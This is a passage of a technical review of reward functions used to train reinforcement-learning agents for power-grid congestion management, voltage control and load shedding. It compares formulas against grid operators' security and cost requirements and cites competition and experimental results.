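This is weaker evidence for survival as a reward than it may seem, because the score itself mostly measures survival. In the example, more than doubling the operating cost changes the score by only a third of a point. A survival reward is therefore only slightly misspecified relative to the score, but it could be badly misspecified relative to a transmission system operator's duty to choose economically efficient actions, and the ranking would barely show it. Baidu's lead probably owed more to its training method than to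 its reward. In the last weeks of the competition, the team added an evolutionary search over the weights of its neural network, and its score rose by ten points.

Training directly on the official cost would have been worse. Grid2Op's code carries a warning that this cost "must not" serve as a reward, because it has to be minimised while agents maximise their reward, and because it is not scaled. Reversing the sign would not be enough, because the function covers only operating costs and the scoring code adds the charge for a blackout afterwards. When a step ends in an error, the function returns a cost of 1, compared with €267 for an ordinary step of losses in the example. An agent rewarded with the negative of this cost would do best by causing a blackout immediately. Grid2Op's documentation recommends, as the closest alternative, a ready-made reward that penalises redispatch and losses.

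An agent can also score well by exploiting the simulator's rules. In the talk *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*, Marot (2020), one of the organisers, describes how the winner of the first 2020 competition handled overloads. The agent disconnected an overloaded line just before the simulator would have done so, so that the line stayed available. Under the rules of the second competition, a line that trips automatically stays out for 12 steps, or an hour, while an agent that switches a line itself must wait only three steps. The winning agent avoided the shorter wait too, by alternating between the different ways of connecting and disconnecting a line. Marot called the strategy "smart but risky". The waiting times represent the physical limits of real equipment, and nothing in the score discourages an agent from getting round them.

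### Later editions

The organisers' list, L2RPN's *Competitions*, covers the editions from 2019 to 2022. The 2021 edition turned to cooperation between agents and human operators. Grid2Op's *Releases* adds a 2023 edition for the Paris area.

The 2022 edition simulated a nearly carbon-free grid, with less than 3% of its electricity from fossil fuels, and added seven batteries. Its score still counted the costs of losses, operation and blackouts, but Grid2Op's code for that year prices battery use at a flat €10 per megawatt-hour instead of the marginal price. In the example, using the battery would then cost one-eighth as much as curtailing the same amount of wind, so agents have an incentive to store surplus power.

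The organisers supplied an example agent that year, and they too trained it with a reward for survival alone. The learned part of the agent could only curtail renewable plants and use batteries, and its reward did not include the cost of either action.

Serré and colleagues also tested how heavily loaded the busiest line should be before this learned part took over from simple rules, and a threshold of 0.99 scored best. They explain that the learned policy sometimes took destructive actions, so using it rarely was safer. The result may therefore reflect a weak policy more than a fault in the score. Still, when a line is loaded to 0.98, the grid often could not survive the loss of a neighbouring line, and the score did not reward acting earlier.

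In 2023 the organisers split the score into three parts. Grid2Op (2023) gives a weight of 0.6 to the earlier cost score, 0.25 to the quality of the agent's alerts to the operator and 0.15 to the use of new renewable sources. The last part could greatly change how agents treat wind and solar plants. Curtailing 30 megawatts throughout the example week would lower the score by less than a fifth of a point on the 2020 scale, whereas in 2023 up to 15 points depended directly on using renewable power.

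### The score against the operating rules

The table compares the 2020 score with the requirements that transmission system operators have to meet.

| Requirement | Treatment in the 2020 score |
|---|---|
| Thermal limits | No charge for an overload unless it ends in a blackout |
| N-1 | No term; on the Robustness track, the opponent tests some line losses |
| Voltage | No term; the simulator controls voltage |
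| Frequency | No term; the simulator balances generation and load |
| Stability | No term, and no simulation of it |
| Time to restore security | No term |
| Cost | Losses and redispatch, at one price for all plants; switching is free |

Only the last row has its own term in the score. The score penalizes cascading failures through the blackout charge after they happen, but it does not penalize the risk of one. Two agents could finish a week with equal scores even if one kept the grid N-1 secure throughout and the other left it in a state every evening where a single lightning strike could collapse it.

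The opponent closes part of this gap by turning some of the risk into actual failures. Marot and colleagues' retrospective reports the effect on two agents' scores. An agent that another Baidu entrant had built for the first 2020 competition, which had no opponent, scored 58.21 there but 19.10 when the organisers ran it in the second competition's environment with the opponent switched on. Baidu's later agent, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 without it and 61.05 with it. The first competition had therefore given a high score to an agent that could not cope with unexpected line losses.

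Even with an opponent, the test is narrower than the N-1 rule. The opponent disconnects only lines, whereas the rule also covers generators and other equipment. Entrants also knew how the opponent chose which lines to disconnect. Its daily attacks encourage agents to be cautious about the lines it attacks most often, but agents may learn little about the rest of the grid.

The lack of a penalty for switching matters because switching was the agents' main tool. In one December week, the opponent disconnected a major line at six in the morning, and Baidu's agent carried out 20 actions over the next four hours to keep the grid running. Some were coordinated sequences of three to five actions, which the organisers considered beyond what human operators can readily work out. The score penalised none of these actions, although on a real grid each would have carried a small risk of a short circuit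 or a failed switch. The agent later failed to keep the grid running after another attack, which the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such agents would serve better as assistants to operators than as autonomous controllers.

The organisers left out voltage because it would have made the problem much more complex, and Kelly and colleagues suggested that later editions might add voltage control and balancing. Agents also could not shed load. According to the retrospective, two Robustness weeks looked nearly impossible without load shedding or voltage control. An operator in that position could shed load in a few districts, but in the competition, losing even one district would have ended the episode.

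## The reward functions of published congestion agents

Most designers of grid agents trained them on rewards based on line loading, and few used anything like the competitions' cost score. Van der Sar and colleagues collected these rewards in their survey, taking undocumented ones from the agents' code. They label most agents by method and year, so DDQN-2019 is a 2019 agent trained with the DDQN method. The agents mainly relieve congestion, the overloading of lines, by changing the grid's topology.

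### Six kinds of reward

A survival reward is 1 for every step the grid stays up and 0 when it fails. It does not depend on how the agent kept the grid up.

A line-margin reward adds up the spare capacity of every line. The survey's formula simplifies to the score of the 2019 competition, in which a line with loading $\rho_\ell$ contributes $1-\rho_\ell^2$, or zero if it is overloaded.

Some designers divide the sum by the number of lines. The A3C-2020 reward also subtracts 50 times the excess loading of each overloaded line.

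Rewards based on the worst line loading, $\rho_{\max}$, ignore all the other lines:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\begin{cases}2-\rho_{\max} & \text{if } \rho_{\max}<0.95\\ 2-2\rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward drops from 1.05 to 0.10 as the worst loading reaches 0.95, which gives the agent a strong incentive to keep that loading a little below the thermal limit.

The energy-loss reward is total consumption divided by total generation, minus 0.9. Generation exceeds consumption only by the power lost in the grid, so the reward cannot exceed 0.1, and it is negative if the grid loses more than a tenth of the generated power.

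AlphaZero-2022, which won the 2022 competition, trained on a reward that combines overloads with the number of disconnected lines, $n_{\text{off}}$:

$$R_{\text{Alpha}}=e^{-u-0.5\,n_{\text{off}}}.$$

When no line is overloaded, $u$ is the amount by which the worst loading exceeds 0.5. If any line is overloaded, $u$ is the sum of the loadings of all the overloaded lines. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) instead subtracts 0.5 from each of those loadings before summing.

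The last kind is a weighted mixture that includes cost. D3QN-2020 trained on four parts: the cost of redispatch and losses (weight 30), overloads (200), distance from the original topology (20) and spare line capacity (3). These weights do not show which part mattered most, because that also depends on the scale of each part. The reward of BDQN-2024 is simpler:

$$R_{\text{mix}}=0.7\,R_e+0.3\,R_c.$$

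$R_e$ is the unused share of the power plants' total capacity, with each plant weighted by its cost, so it is highest when expensive plants produce little. $R_c$ is 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines.

The table shows which agents used each kind of reward and what they received at the end of an episode.

| Kind of reward | Agents | At the end of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | D3QN-2022 | 0 for a blackout |
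| Summed margins | DDQN-2019, A3C-2020, CEM-2021, HRL-2023, CCMA-2025 | For a blackout: −1, −200, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 respectively |
| Worst line loading | Binbinchen-2020, PowRL-2022 | −300 for a blackout, 500 for finishing |
| Worst line loading | Curriculum-2023, LJNAgent-2024 | −10 for a blackout |
| Energy losses | SMAAC-2021, MARL-2023 | −1 for a blackout |
| Overloads plus lost lines | AlphaZero-2022 | No separate term |
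| Mixture with cost | D3QN-2020 | No separate term |
| Mixture with cost | BDQN-2024 | −20 for a blackout |

The organisers of the 2020 competition describe the reward of Baidu's winning agent as survival, while van der Sar and colleagues list the agent as trained without a reward. The two accounts may be compatible, because an evolutionary search over a neural network's weights needs only one result per episode, such as the number of steps survived.

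The cost part of BDQN-2024's reward probably had little influence on what the agent learned, even though it carried most of the weight. As far as van der Sar and colleagues could tell, the agent could only regroup connections inside substations. These actions don't change the power plants' schedules, and they change generation only slightly, by altering how much power the grid loses. The agent could therefore hardly affect the cost part, except by keeping the grid running and so collecting it for longer.

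### Three sets of loadings under each reward

In this example, three lines in a larger grid have equal limits and resistance. In one state, each line has a loading of 0.6. In another, one line is at 0.98 and the others are at 0.2. In a third, one line is overloaded at 1.3 and the others are at 0.1. These states are illustrative, not simulated. For the energy-loss reward, we assume that consumption is the same in all three states and that losses in the balanced state are 2% of consumption.

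The last column of the table shows the second state after the agent switches out the line at 0.98 and its power divides equally between the other two. For BDQN-2024, the table gives only the line-loading part of the reward, $R_c$.

| Reward | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.98, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Off, 0.69, 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed margins | 1.92 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
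| Worst line loading | 1.4 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 1.31 |
| Energy losses | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Overloads plus lost lines | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| BDQN-2024, line part | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Summed margins give the overloaded state the highest reward of the three. The overloaded line adds nothing, but the two nearly empty lines add 0.99 each, and together they add more than three moderately loaded lines do. BDQN-2024's average also puts the overloaded state above the balanced one. The energy-loss reward correctly ranks the overloaded state last, but scores the state with a line at 0.98 slightly above the one with an even spread. Only the worst-loading reward and AlphaZero-2022's reward put the three states in the order an operator would choose.

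Maximising reward over a whole episode may reverse these preferences. Under summed margins, the overloaded state earns the agent 0.06 more per step than the balanced one. If the line trips after three steps and the grid collapses, the agent has gained 0.18 but loses about 1.92 at every remaining step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a balanced grid that never failed would be worth 192, so the prospect of a blackout deters the agent even without a penalty.

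If the trip does not cause a blackout, the deterrent is much weaker. Suppose the line at 1.3 trips and its power divides equally between the other two, raising each to 0.75. The agent then earns 1.875 per step, only 2% less than in the balanced state, although the grid has lost a line and is closer to a cascading failure.

A3C-2020's extra penalty corrects the ranking. It subtracts 15 points for an overload of 0.3, so the overloaded state scores about −13. The worst-loading reward also penalises the overload, but it does not depend on how many lines are overloaded, so one line at 1.3 and three lines at 1.3 both score −0.6. AlphaZero-2022's reward sums over all the overloaded lines, so the two cases score differently.

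LJNAgent-2024 receives the worst-loading reward, plus 4 points for each step on which it does nothing. This bonus discourages unnecessary switching, but it is twice the difference in reward between the balanced and overloaded states. In a single step, doing nothing about a line loaded at 1.3 earns 3.4, while a topology action that brings the worst loading down to 0.6 earns 1.4. Without discounting, the two choices earn the same total after two steps and acting earns more from the third, provided the agent does nothing after that action. An agent that gives little weight to future rewards could therefore act too late, since an overloaded line stays in service for only a few steps.

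None of these rewards measures N-1 security, because none includes the loadings that would follow a line failure. Curriculum-2023 and LJNAgent-2024 may still have learned to prepare for such failures, because they were first trained to imitate a program that selects N-1 secure actions. Their later reinforcement learning used the worst-loading reward, which did not directly reward them for continuing to choose such actions.

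### Full marks for a disconnected line

A disconnected line carries no power, so its loading is zero and the margin formula gives it the highest possible reward, 1. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNReward* confirms this. For each line, the code divides the flow by the thermal limit, caps the result at 1, squares it and subtracts it from 1. It then sums the results for all lines without checking whether they are in service.

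Disconnecting a line also moves its power to other lines and reduces their margins, so the reward can fall. Switching out one of three parallel lines loaded at 0.6 puts the other two at 0.9 and cuts the reward from 1.92 to 1.38. But the reward can rise when loading is uneven. In the last column of the table, switching out the line at 0.98 raises the reward from 1.96 to 2.05, although if either remaining line then failed, the last one would be overloaded at 1.38.

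AlphaZero-2022's reward corrects this directly. Every disconnected line multiplies the reward by about 0.61, so the same switch lowers it from 0.62 to 0.50. BDQN-2024's line part averages over connected lines only and falls from 0.54 to 0.31. The worst-loading and energy-loss rewards have no such correction. The worst-loading reward rises from 0.04 to 1.31. The energy-loss reward discourages most disconnections because losing a line usually increases losses, but here losses fall slightly because the power was so unevenly spread.

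A3C-2020's overload penalty makes the problem worse. The agent could switch lines itself, and disconnecting the line loaded to 1.3 times its limit removes a 15-point penalty and earns the full score for an empty line. Disconnection is sometimes the right action, but the reward does not account for the resulting loss of grid security.

Handwritten rules limited the damage in practice. Since the first 2020 competition, most designers have had their agents reconnect lines automatically when possible. Many also restricted the learned part to regrouping connections inside substations. Such an agent can't switch out a line to collect the maximum score for an empty one, but it still loses little reward when an overloaded line trips.

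The description that accompanies RTE's code defines the reward as the sum of squared margins, $(1-\rho_\ell)^2$, but the code calculates a different formula. The code's formula gives more for relieving a busy line than a lightly loaded one, and the described formula reverses this incentive. It gives 0.03 for lowering a loading from 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.15 for lowering one from 0.3 to 0.2, so an agent would gain most by relieving lines that are already nearly empty. The three states would score 0.48, 1.28 and 1.62, which would favor the overload even more strongly. A researcher who reimplemented the reward from the description would get a worse one than the original.

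### Comparing the rewards by experiment

Van der Sar and colleagues tested six rewards on a simulated grid of 14 substations, keeping the learning method and the other settings fixed. For each reward, they trained five agents for 100,000 interactions with the simulator and averaged the results. They ran the experiment once without an opponent and once with an opponent that disconnected lines during training. The table shows the share of steps that the agents survived in tests without an opponent.

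| Reward | Trained without an opponent | Trained with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Summed margins | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Summed margins, plus 500 for finishing and −300 for a blackout | 89.1% | 44.9% |
| Survival | 87.8% | 68.7% |
| Worst line loading | 86.1% | 46.1% |
| Energy losses | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| Overloads plus lost lines | 86.5% | 74.2% |

Van der Sar and colleagues concluded that the choice of reward had a minimal effect on the final agents, though they noted that AlphaZero-2022's reward did relatively well after training with an opponent. Their conclusion fits the left column, where the best and worst results differ by less than five percentage points, but not the right column, where they differ by 29. The reward with the large bonus and penalty gave the best result in one column and the worst in the other.

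Some of the spread in the right column may be due to chance, since each figure averages only five agents. Unfinished training may also contribute, because the agents with the worst-loading and energy-loss rewards still seemed to be improving when training with the opponent stopped. Even so, the 29-point range is too wide to support a general conclusion that the reward matters little.

When the researchers also attacked the grid during the test, no agent completed an episode. Agents trained with an opponent survived 5.5 to 6.0% of the steps, and those trained without one survived 4.3 to 4.9%. The test was too hard to be useful for comparing rewards. Even a controller that simulated each available action and chose the one with the lowest maximum line loading survived only 9% of the steps. Van der Sar and colleagues cite other work in which losing certain lines left the network almost inoperable,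 and they suggest repeating the experiment with a more balanced opponent.

The same controller survived every step when there were no attacks, so it would have earned the maximum survival reward. The agents trained on that reward earned about 88% of the maximum. Judged by this comparison with a handwritten controller, the agents fell short because of the learning rather than the reward. The experiment mostly measured how easily an agent could learn to survive from each reward.

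The evaluation could not have revealed most kinds of misspecification because it did not measure cost or N-1 security. It measured survival, time spent overloaded, computing time, and how many substations and configurations the agents used. Two rewards could have produced equal survival but very different losses, or very different numbers of hours in which one line failure would have started a cascade.

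Nearly all of these rewards are positive at each step of normal operation, so an agent that survives longer almost always collects more. With summed margins, the reward differs by only 3% across the three example states, while a blackout ends all further reward. On a grid where survival is the main difficulty, agents trained on such rewards all learn mainly to survive, even though the formulas differ.

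Van der Sar and colleagues later combined the best settings from all their experiments. For the agents that faced an opponent, these settings included AlphaZero-2022's reward, and the agents survived 8.6% of the steps. Going back to summed margins lowered this to 7.9%, the second-largest drop among the five settings the researchers reversed one at a time. For the agents without an opponent, removing the bonus and penalty made almost no difference.

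Zetto and colleagues found a much larger effect on a grid of the same size. Their agent uses tree search, which simulates possible sequences of actions before choosing one. It completed 98.4% of the steps with the survival reward, compared with 92.8% with AlphaZero-2022's reward, 83% with the energy-loss reward and 56% with D3QN-2020's mixture. These figures are averages of the best performance in each of four training runs. The energy-loss agents trained so slowly that they did not complete the planned number of training steps.

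Zetto and colleagues explain that rewards with several objectives can distract the search from survival. Their search also favoured the survival reward because it selected the action whose branch lasted longest. The agent could use only topology actions, so the redispatch costs in D3QN-2020's mixture were irrelevant to it. The mixture also rewarded low losses and closeness to the original topology, neither of which counted in the test. The results show that the survival reward was the best of the six for training this agent to survive. The test did not measure whether that reward leads to secure or economical operation.

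Reports of total reward can hide the same problem. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured risk by the worst line loading. They trained a neural network to predict this loading for each possible action and favoured the actions with the lowest predictions. They describe the reward only as a number from the simulator and report its total along with the number of steps survived.

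On the largest grid, with 118 substations, the paper's agent survived an average of 435 steps of a week, and a standard learning agent survived 113. Their total rewards were about 84,600 and 23,800, or about 194 and 210 per step survived. The standard agent also earned slightly more per step on the two smaller grids. The gains in total reward therefore came entirely from surviving longer, and they are not separate evidence that the paper's agent operated the grid better while it was running.

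### Rewards with several objectives

Combining rewards with fixed weights commits the designer to one trade-off before training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) instead trained a set of policies with different weights, so that an operator could choose among them. They kept separate rewards for line loading, staying close to the original topology, and switching rarely. An outer procedure chose each new set of weights for the largest expected improvement over the policies already found. The team included staff of two transmission system operators, 50Hertz and TenneT.

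The method was tested on a toy grid with five substations and compared with an agent trained on line loading alone. The table shows what share of a week each agent survived.

| Random line outages | Several objectives | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

Rewarding restraint in switching could well make an agent more robust, because a grid usually withstands failures better when its substations are not split. But Lautenbacher and colleagues selected the longest-surviving policy from each set, which they could not do for the comparison agent. They also tested on only two scenarios. The agents with several objectives did better with two outages a day than with none, and the comparison agents did better with four than with two, so chance probably accounts for several points.

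One published reward for rare switching gives an agent a reason to postpone a necessary switch until the end of a fixed interval, such as an hour or a day. The reward counts the switching actions within the interval and applies a penalty at every step once the count is above zero. The count resets when the next interval begins. With a one-day interval and five-minute steps, a switch just after midnight brings a penalty at nearly 288 steps, but the same switch in the last five minutes of the day brings a penalty at only one. Applying the penalty once per switch would remove this incentive.

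The formula they print for their line-loading reward also matches the description in RTE's code, not what the code calculates. They use RTE's name for the reward, so they may well have run RTE's code, in which case their agents trained on a better formula than the printed one. They left operating cost to future work.

*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) includes N-1 security directly in the reward. The paper uses historical data from TenneT to plan the topology of a 1,338-line grid a day ahead, hour by hour. TenneT's objectives include low flows with all lines in service, low flows after the loss of any one element, few switching times, few split substations, and small changes between successive topologies. The paper uses two of these, the worst loading after a single loss and the number of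 switching times.

One of their agents received this reward for each hour:

$$R=0.95\,f\!\left(\rho^{N-1}_{\max}\right)+0.05\,s.$$

Here $\rho^{N-1}_{\max}$ is the worst loading that the loss of any one element would cause, $f$ is a function that falls as this loading rises, and $s$ is 1 if the topology stays the same as in the previous hour and 0 otherwise. The formula trades security against keeping the topology unchanged. Suppose $f$ falls by 1 for each unit of loading. If the worst loading after a failure is 1.04, a switch that lowers it to 1.0 gains 0.038 in that hour but loses 0.05 for changing the topology. The agent would get a higher reward by leaving the grid insecure for an hour, although switching would give the higher reward if the improvement lasted for two.

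Another agent planned each hour separately. Its reward gave a weight of 0.7 to the number of following hours in which the chosen topology would remain N-1 secure, and 0.15 each to the worst loading in the current hour and the worst loading in those later hours. This favors topologies that can stay in place, so it discourages switching even though the reward has no penalty for each switch.

El Manyari and colleagues reduced the influence of the weights after training. For each possible number of switching times in a day, a planning program used the agent's suggestions to look for the plan that kept the worst loading lowest. It then discarded any plan if another had both fewer switching times and a lower worst loading. An operator could compare the remaining plans to see how much security each additional switching time would add.

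The researchers counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept every line below its limit after any single outage. Their methods solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data and more than 75% of 181 later days, outperforming a set of fixed strategies from TenneT's experts. Unlike survival, these results are direct evidence about N-1 security. But the researchers calculated flows with an approximation that leaves out voltage, and the reward included neither redispatch nor losses.

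A more complete reward comes from Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*. Their agent could switch lines, redispatch power plants and adjust the plants' voltage settings, one action at a time. With their weights, the reward for each step is

$$R_t=1-25\,n_0-0.5\,n_1+20\,\zeta-0.02\,|\Delta P|-20\,|\Delta V|-\psi.$$

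$n_0$ is the number of overloads now, and $n_1$ is the number that would occur after single-line outages. $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the grid's slowest-fading oscillation dies out after a disturbance. $\Delta P$ is the change in a plant's output in megawatts, $\Delta V$ is the change in its voltage setting as a fraction of the nominal voltage, and $\psi$ is a penalty applied when the plant that balances the grid exceeds its limits. If the power-flow calculation finds no solution, the episode ends with a reward of −10,000.

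These weights let the agent trade security against other objectives. An overload that would follow a line loss carries a penalty of 0.5 per step, one-fiftieth of the penalty for an actual overload and the same as for a single 25-megawatt redispatch. Removing the potential overload with a 50-megawatt redispatch therefore increases the agent's total reward only if it would otherwise have lasted more than two steps. Improved damping can also outweigh N-1 security. In one of the paper's examples, the damping ratio was 15.4% with the agent and 7.8% without it. That difference adds 1.5 points to the reward per step, as much as three potential overloads subtract.

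In the tests, the agents rarely made such trades. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran each trained agent through 500 episodes of 20 steps on a nine-node grid. The highest average penalties they report correspond to about one actual overload and 21 potential ones in 10,000 steps. The agents also achieved much better damping than agents trained without that term. However, a policy that stayed idle unless it found an actual or potential overload lost points mainly because the balancing plant exceeded its limits. The grid was probably seldom congested, so the episodes did little to test the line-security weights.

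The reward also counts overloads without measuring them. Reducing a line's loading from 1.5 to 1.1 earns nothing, because the line remains overloaded.

The agent loses points for redispatch only at the step when a plant's output changes, so it loses 1 point for a 50-megawatt change whether the change lasts for one step or the whole episode. But a transmission system operator pays for as long as the plant stays off its market schedule, and the competitions' score penalizes redispatch at every step.

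## Rewards for voltage control and emergency load shedding

Agents trained to relieve congestion mostly leave voltage control to the simulator and cannot shed load. Other researchers have trained agents for those two tasks. A voltage-control agent tries to keep voltage within a given range across the whole grid. A load-shedding agent decides, within seconds of a fault, how much consumption to cut so voltage recovers.

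### Per-unit voltage and reactive power

Engineers usually state voltage in per unit, which is the measured voltage divided by the nominal voltage. On a 400,000-volt line, 0.95 per unit is 380,000 volts. Most of the studies below treat 0.95 to 1.05 per unit as the acceptable band at every bus (a connection point in a grid model).

Operators raise or lower voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Injecting it at a bus raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power plants and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can do both. Moving reactive power along a line requires current, which adds to the losses.

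In distribution grids, which carry power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses, controlling voltage can conflict with limiting energy losses. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) derive this conflict for a single line in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. Suppose solar panels at the end of a line push the voltage there up to 1.08 times its nominal value, and the line's resistance equals its reactance, its opposition to changes in current. By their approximation, absorbing enough reactive power to lower the voltage to 1.05 raises the line's losses by about 15%, and lowering it to 1.00 doubles them. A reward that keeps pulling voltage towards 1.00 therefore increases losses to achieve a voltage reduction that no limit requires.

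### Grid Mind's reward in steps

The best-known voltage agent for transmission grids is Grid Mind, which was later tried on the grid of a Chinese province. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Duan, Shi and colleagues (2020) followed with *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*. The agent chooses the voltage that each power plant should hold. The developers' patent application, Shi, Diao and colleagues (2020), *Autonomous Voltage Control for Power System Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the reward for each action:

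$$R=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05}\\ -100 & \text{if any bus is below 0.8 or above 1.25}\\ -50 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An episode starts with one grid condition and ends when the agent has fixed all the voltages or run out of actions, or when the power-flow calculation fails. The application then averages the rewards over the actions taken. An agent that fixes all the voltages with its first action earns 100, and one that needs two actions earns 25.

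Thayer and Overbye (2020), who reproduced the work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, describe the average as an extra reward added to the individual ones. Under that version, an agent that fails to fix the voltages in ten actions receives ten penalties of 50 and an average of −50, for a total of −550. If it drove one bus's voltage below 0.8 and the calculation failed at the first action, it would receive −100 twice, for a total of −200. An agent that could not fix the voltages would therefore score higher by collapsing the grid quickly. It probably could not do this on the small test grid, because plant settings were limited to between 0.95 and 1.05.

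### Smooth penalties

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for distribution grids in which each solar inverter is an agent and all the agents receive the same reward:

$$r=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(v_i)-0.1\,q.$$

$N$ is the number of buses, $v_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$, and $q$ is the average amount of reactive power that the inverters inject or absorb, which stands in for losses. The function $l$ is the voltage penalty, and the researchers compared three shapes for it. Two are the distance from 1.00, $|v-1|$, and its square, $(v-1)^2$. They designed the third, the bowl, to be nearly flat inside the band and steep outside it:

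$$l(v)=\begin{cases}2\,|v-1|-0.095 & \text{if } |v-1|>0.05\\ 0.04-0.01\,\phi(v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.1. The penalty is about 0.0001 at 1.00 and 0.005 at the edge of the band. Outside the band, it rises by 0.02 for every further 0.01 of deviation.

In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) penalized the agent for a bus's voltage only when it was outside the permitted band. The penalty was the product of the voltage's distances to the lower and upper limits, multiplied by 1,000. An action that cleared every voltage and line violation earned a fixed bonus, set at 1,000 for the agent they tested in detail.

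The table applies these rewards to an invented grid of 20 buses. Buses not mentioned are at 1.00, and no line is overloaded. For Wang and colleagues' three shapes, the table gives the sum over all buses and omits the reactive-power term.

| Voltages | Grid Mind | Distance | Squared distance | Bowl | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bus at 0.82 | −50 | −0.18 | −0.0324 | −0.267 | −29.9 |
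| Ten buses at 0.94 | −50 | −0.60 | −0.0360 | −0.251 | −11.0 |
| All 20 buses at 0.96 | 100 | −0.80 | −0.0320 | −0.063 | 1,000 |

A transmission system operator would worry more about the single bus at 0.82 than the ten at 0.94, which would be within the European limits for the largest continental lines. Grid Mind's reward does not distinguish between the two cases. If the agent cannot fix every bus, it earns no extra reward for lifting the worst one from 0.82 to 0.94.

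The distance penalty ranks the three cases backwards. It rates the grid with no violations as the worst, because 20 small deviations add up to more than one large one. Squaring the distance makes the three penalties almost equal. The bowl penalty ranks the cases correctly, but an eleventh bus at 0.94 would reverse the first two. Only Zhou and colleagues' penalty separates the cases clearly.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, no reward shape was best on every network. They trained seven learning methods on networks of 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 inverters respectively, and measured losses and the share of steps on which every bus was in the voltage band. The distance penalty kept voltages in the band most often on the two smaller networks, but it caused the highest losses on the 141-bus network. The bowl-shaped penalty did nearly as well on voltage, with low losses. On the largest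 network, the squared distance was best on both measures, possibly because gentler slopes suit many agents learning at once. Like Grid Mind's reward, the share of steps in the band doesn't distinguish a step with one bus at 0.949 from a step with every bus at 0.82.

They also gave the agents a reward of −200 and ended the episode if the network exceeded its loading capacity. This penalty is large enough to deter agents from ending an episode early to avoid the bowl penalties, which would total only about 64 even with every bus at 0.82 for all 240 steps.

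### What the voltage agents learned

Diao and colleagues reported that, after a few hundred training episodes, Grid Mind fixed most cases in fewer than two actions, even with a line out of service. The test grid had 14 buses and five power plants. Each plant had to take a different one of five settings, so the agent had 120 combinations to choose from. Thayer and Overbye let plants share a setting when they reproduced the test, which gave their agent 3,125 combinations. Without line outages, it succeeded in all 5,000 test episodes using only two combinations. Two were enough because every episode began with voltages that were too high, as three plants started with settings above 1.05, and no load in the tested range would have pulled any bus below 0.95.

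With one line out, the reproduced agent succeeded in 83.8% of episodes. When its first action failed, it often repeated the same action, or the same cycle of actions, until the episode ended. The reward may have contributed to this repetition, because every unsuccessful action earned −50 however close it came to succeeding.

Thayer and Overbye argued for rewarding changes in voltage, so that an agent is rewarded for raising a bus from 0.93 to 0.945 and penalized for letting one slip from 0.96 to 0.94. They tried two versions in a harder test, with wider swings in load, random plant settings and one line always out of service. One version scaled the reward by how far each voltage moved and penalized every action. The other used the net number of buses whose voltage moved the right way and kept every reward between −1 and 1. The table shows how often each controller fixed an episode that began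 with voltages outside the band, with the agents' other settings held equal.

| Controller | Episodes fixed |
|---|---|
| Agent rewarded by distance moved | 36.2% |
| Agent rewarded by number of buses moved | 9.6% |
| Random actions | 16.5% |
| Handwritten rule that adjusts the plant nearest the worst bus | 40.8% |

The version of the reward that counts buses did worse than chance, and it gives the agent an incentive to delay. Correcting every bus at once earned 1 and ended the episode, but first moving some buses in the right direction earned up to 0.75 and left the 1 still available. When the reward depends on distance, splitting a correction into two parts earns nothing extra and uses another action. The incentive to delay may explain part of the performance gap, since each episode allowed only ten actions.

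Zhou and colleagues found that the size of the success bonus mattered more than the shape of the penalty. They trained an agent on 9,433 snapshots of the grid in the Chinese province of Jiangsu and tested it on another 1,000, all with violations to fix. The agent never learned a good policy with a bonus of zero, needed 3,400 training steps with a bonus of 1, and needed 900 with a bonus of 80 or more. When they replaced the shaped penalty with a flat −1 for every failed action, the agent learned just as quickly with a bonus of 1,000.

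The flat −1 penalty without any bonus also failed, although the agent would have maximised that reward by fixing the grid in as few actions as possible. The reward matched the goal but was hard to learn from. The trained agent fixed all but 22 of the 1,000 test cases with one action. The test counted only complete fixes, so its results give little information about the other 22. An agent trained on the flat penalty would have no reason to reduce a violation it could not remove, so the shape of the penalty would matter in such cases.

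### Equipment wear and losses

A reward based only on voltage does not penalize wear on the equipment that controls it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this omission in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, written with staff of ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States. They used a stepped reward like Grid Mind's and let the agent adjust the voltage ratios of 17 transformers. Each adjustment wears a mechanical switch, and the agent adjusted all 17 transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 simulated cases.

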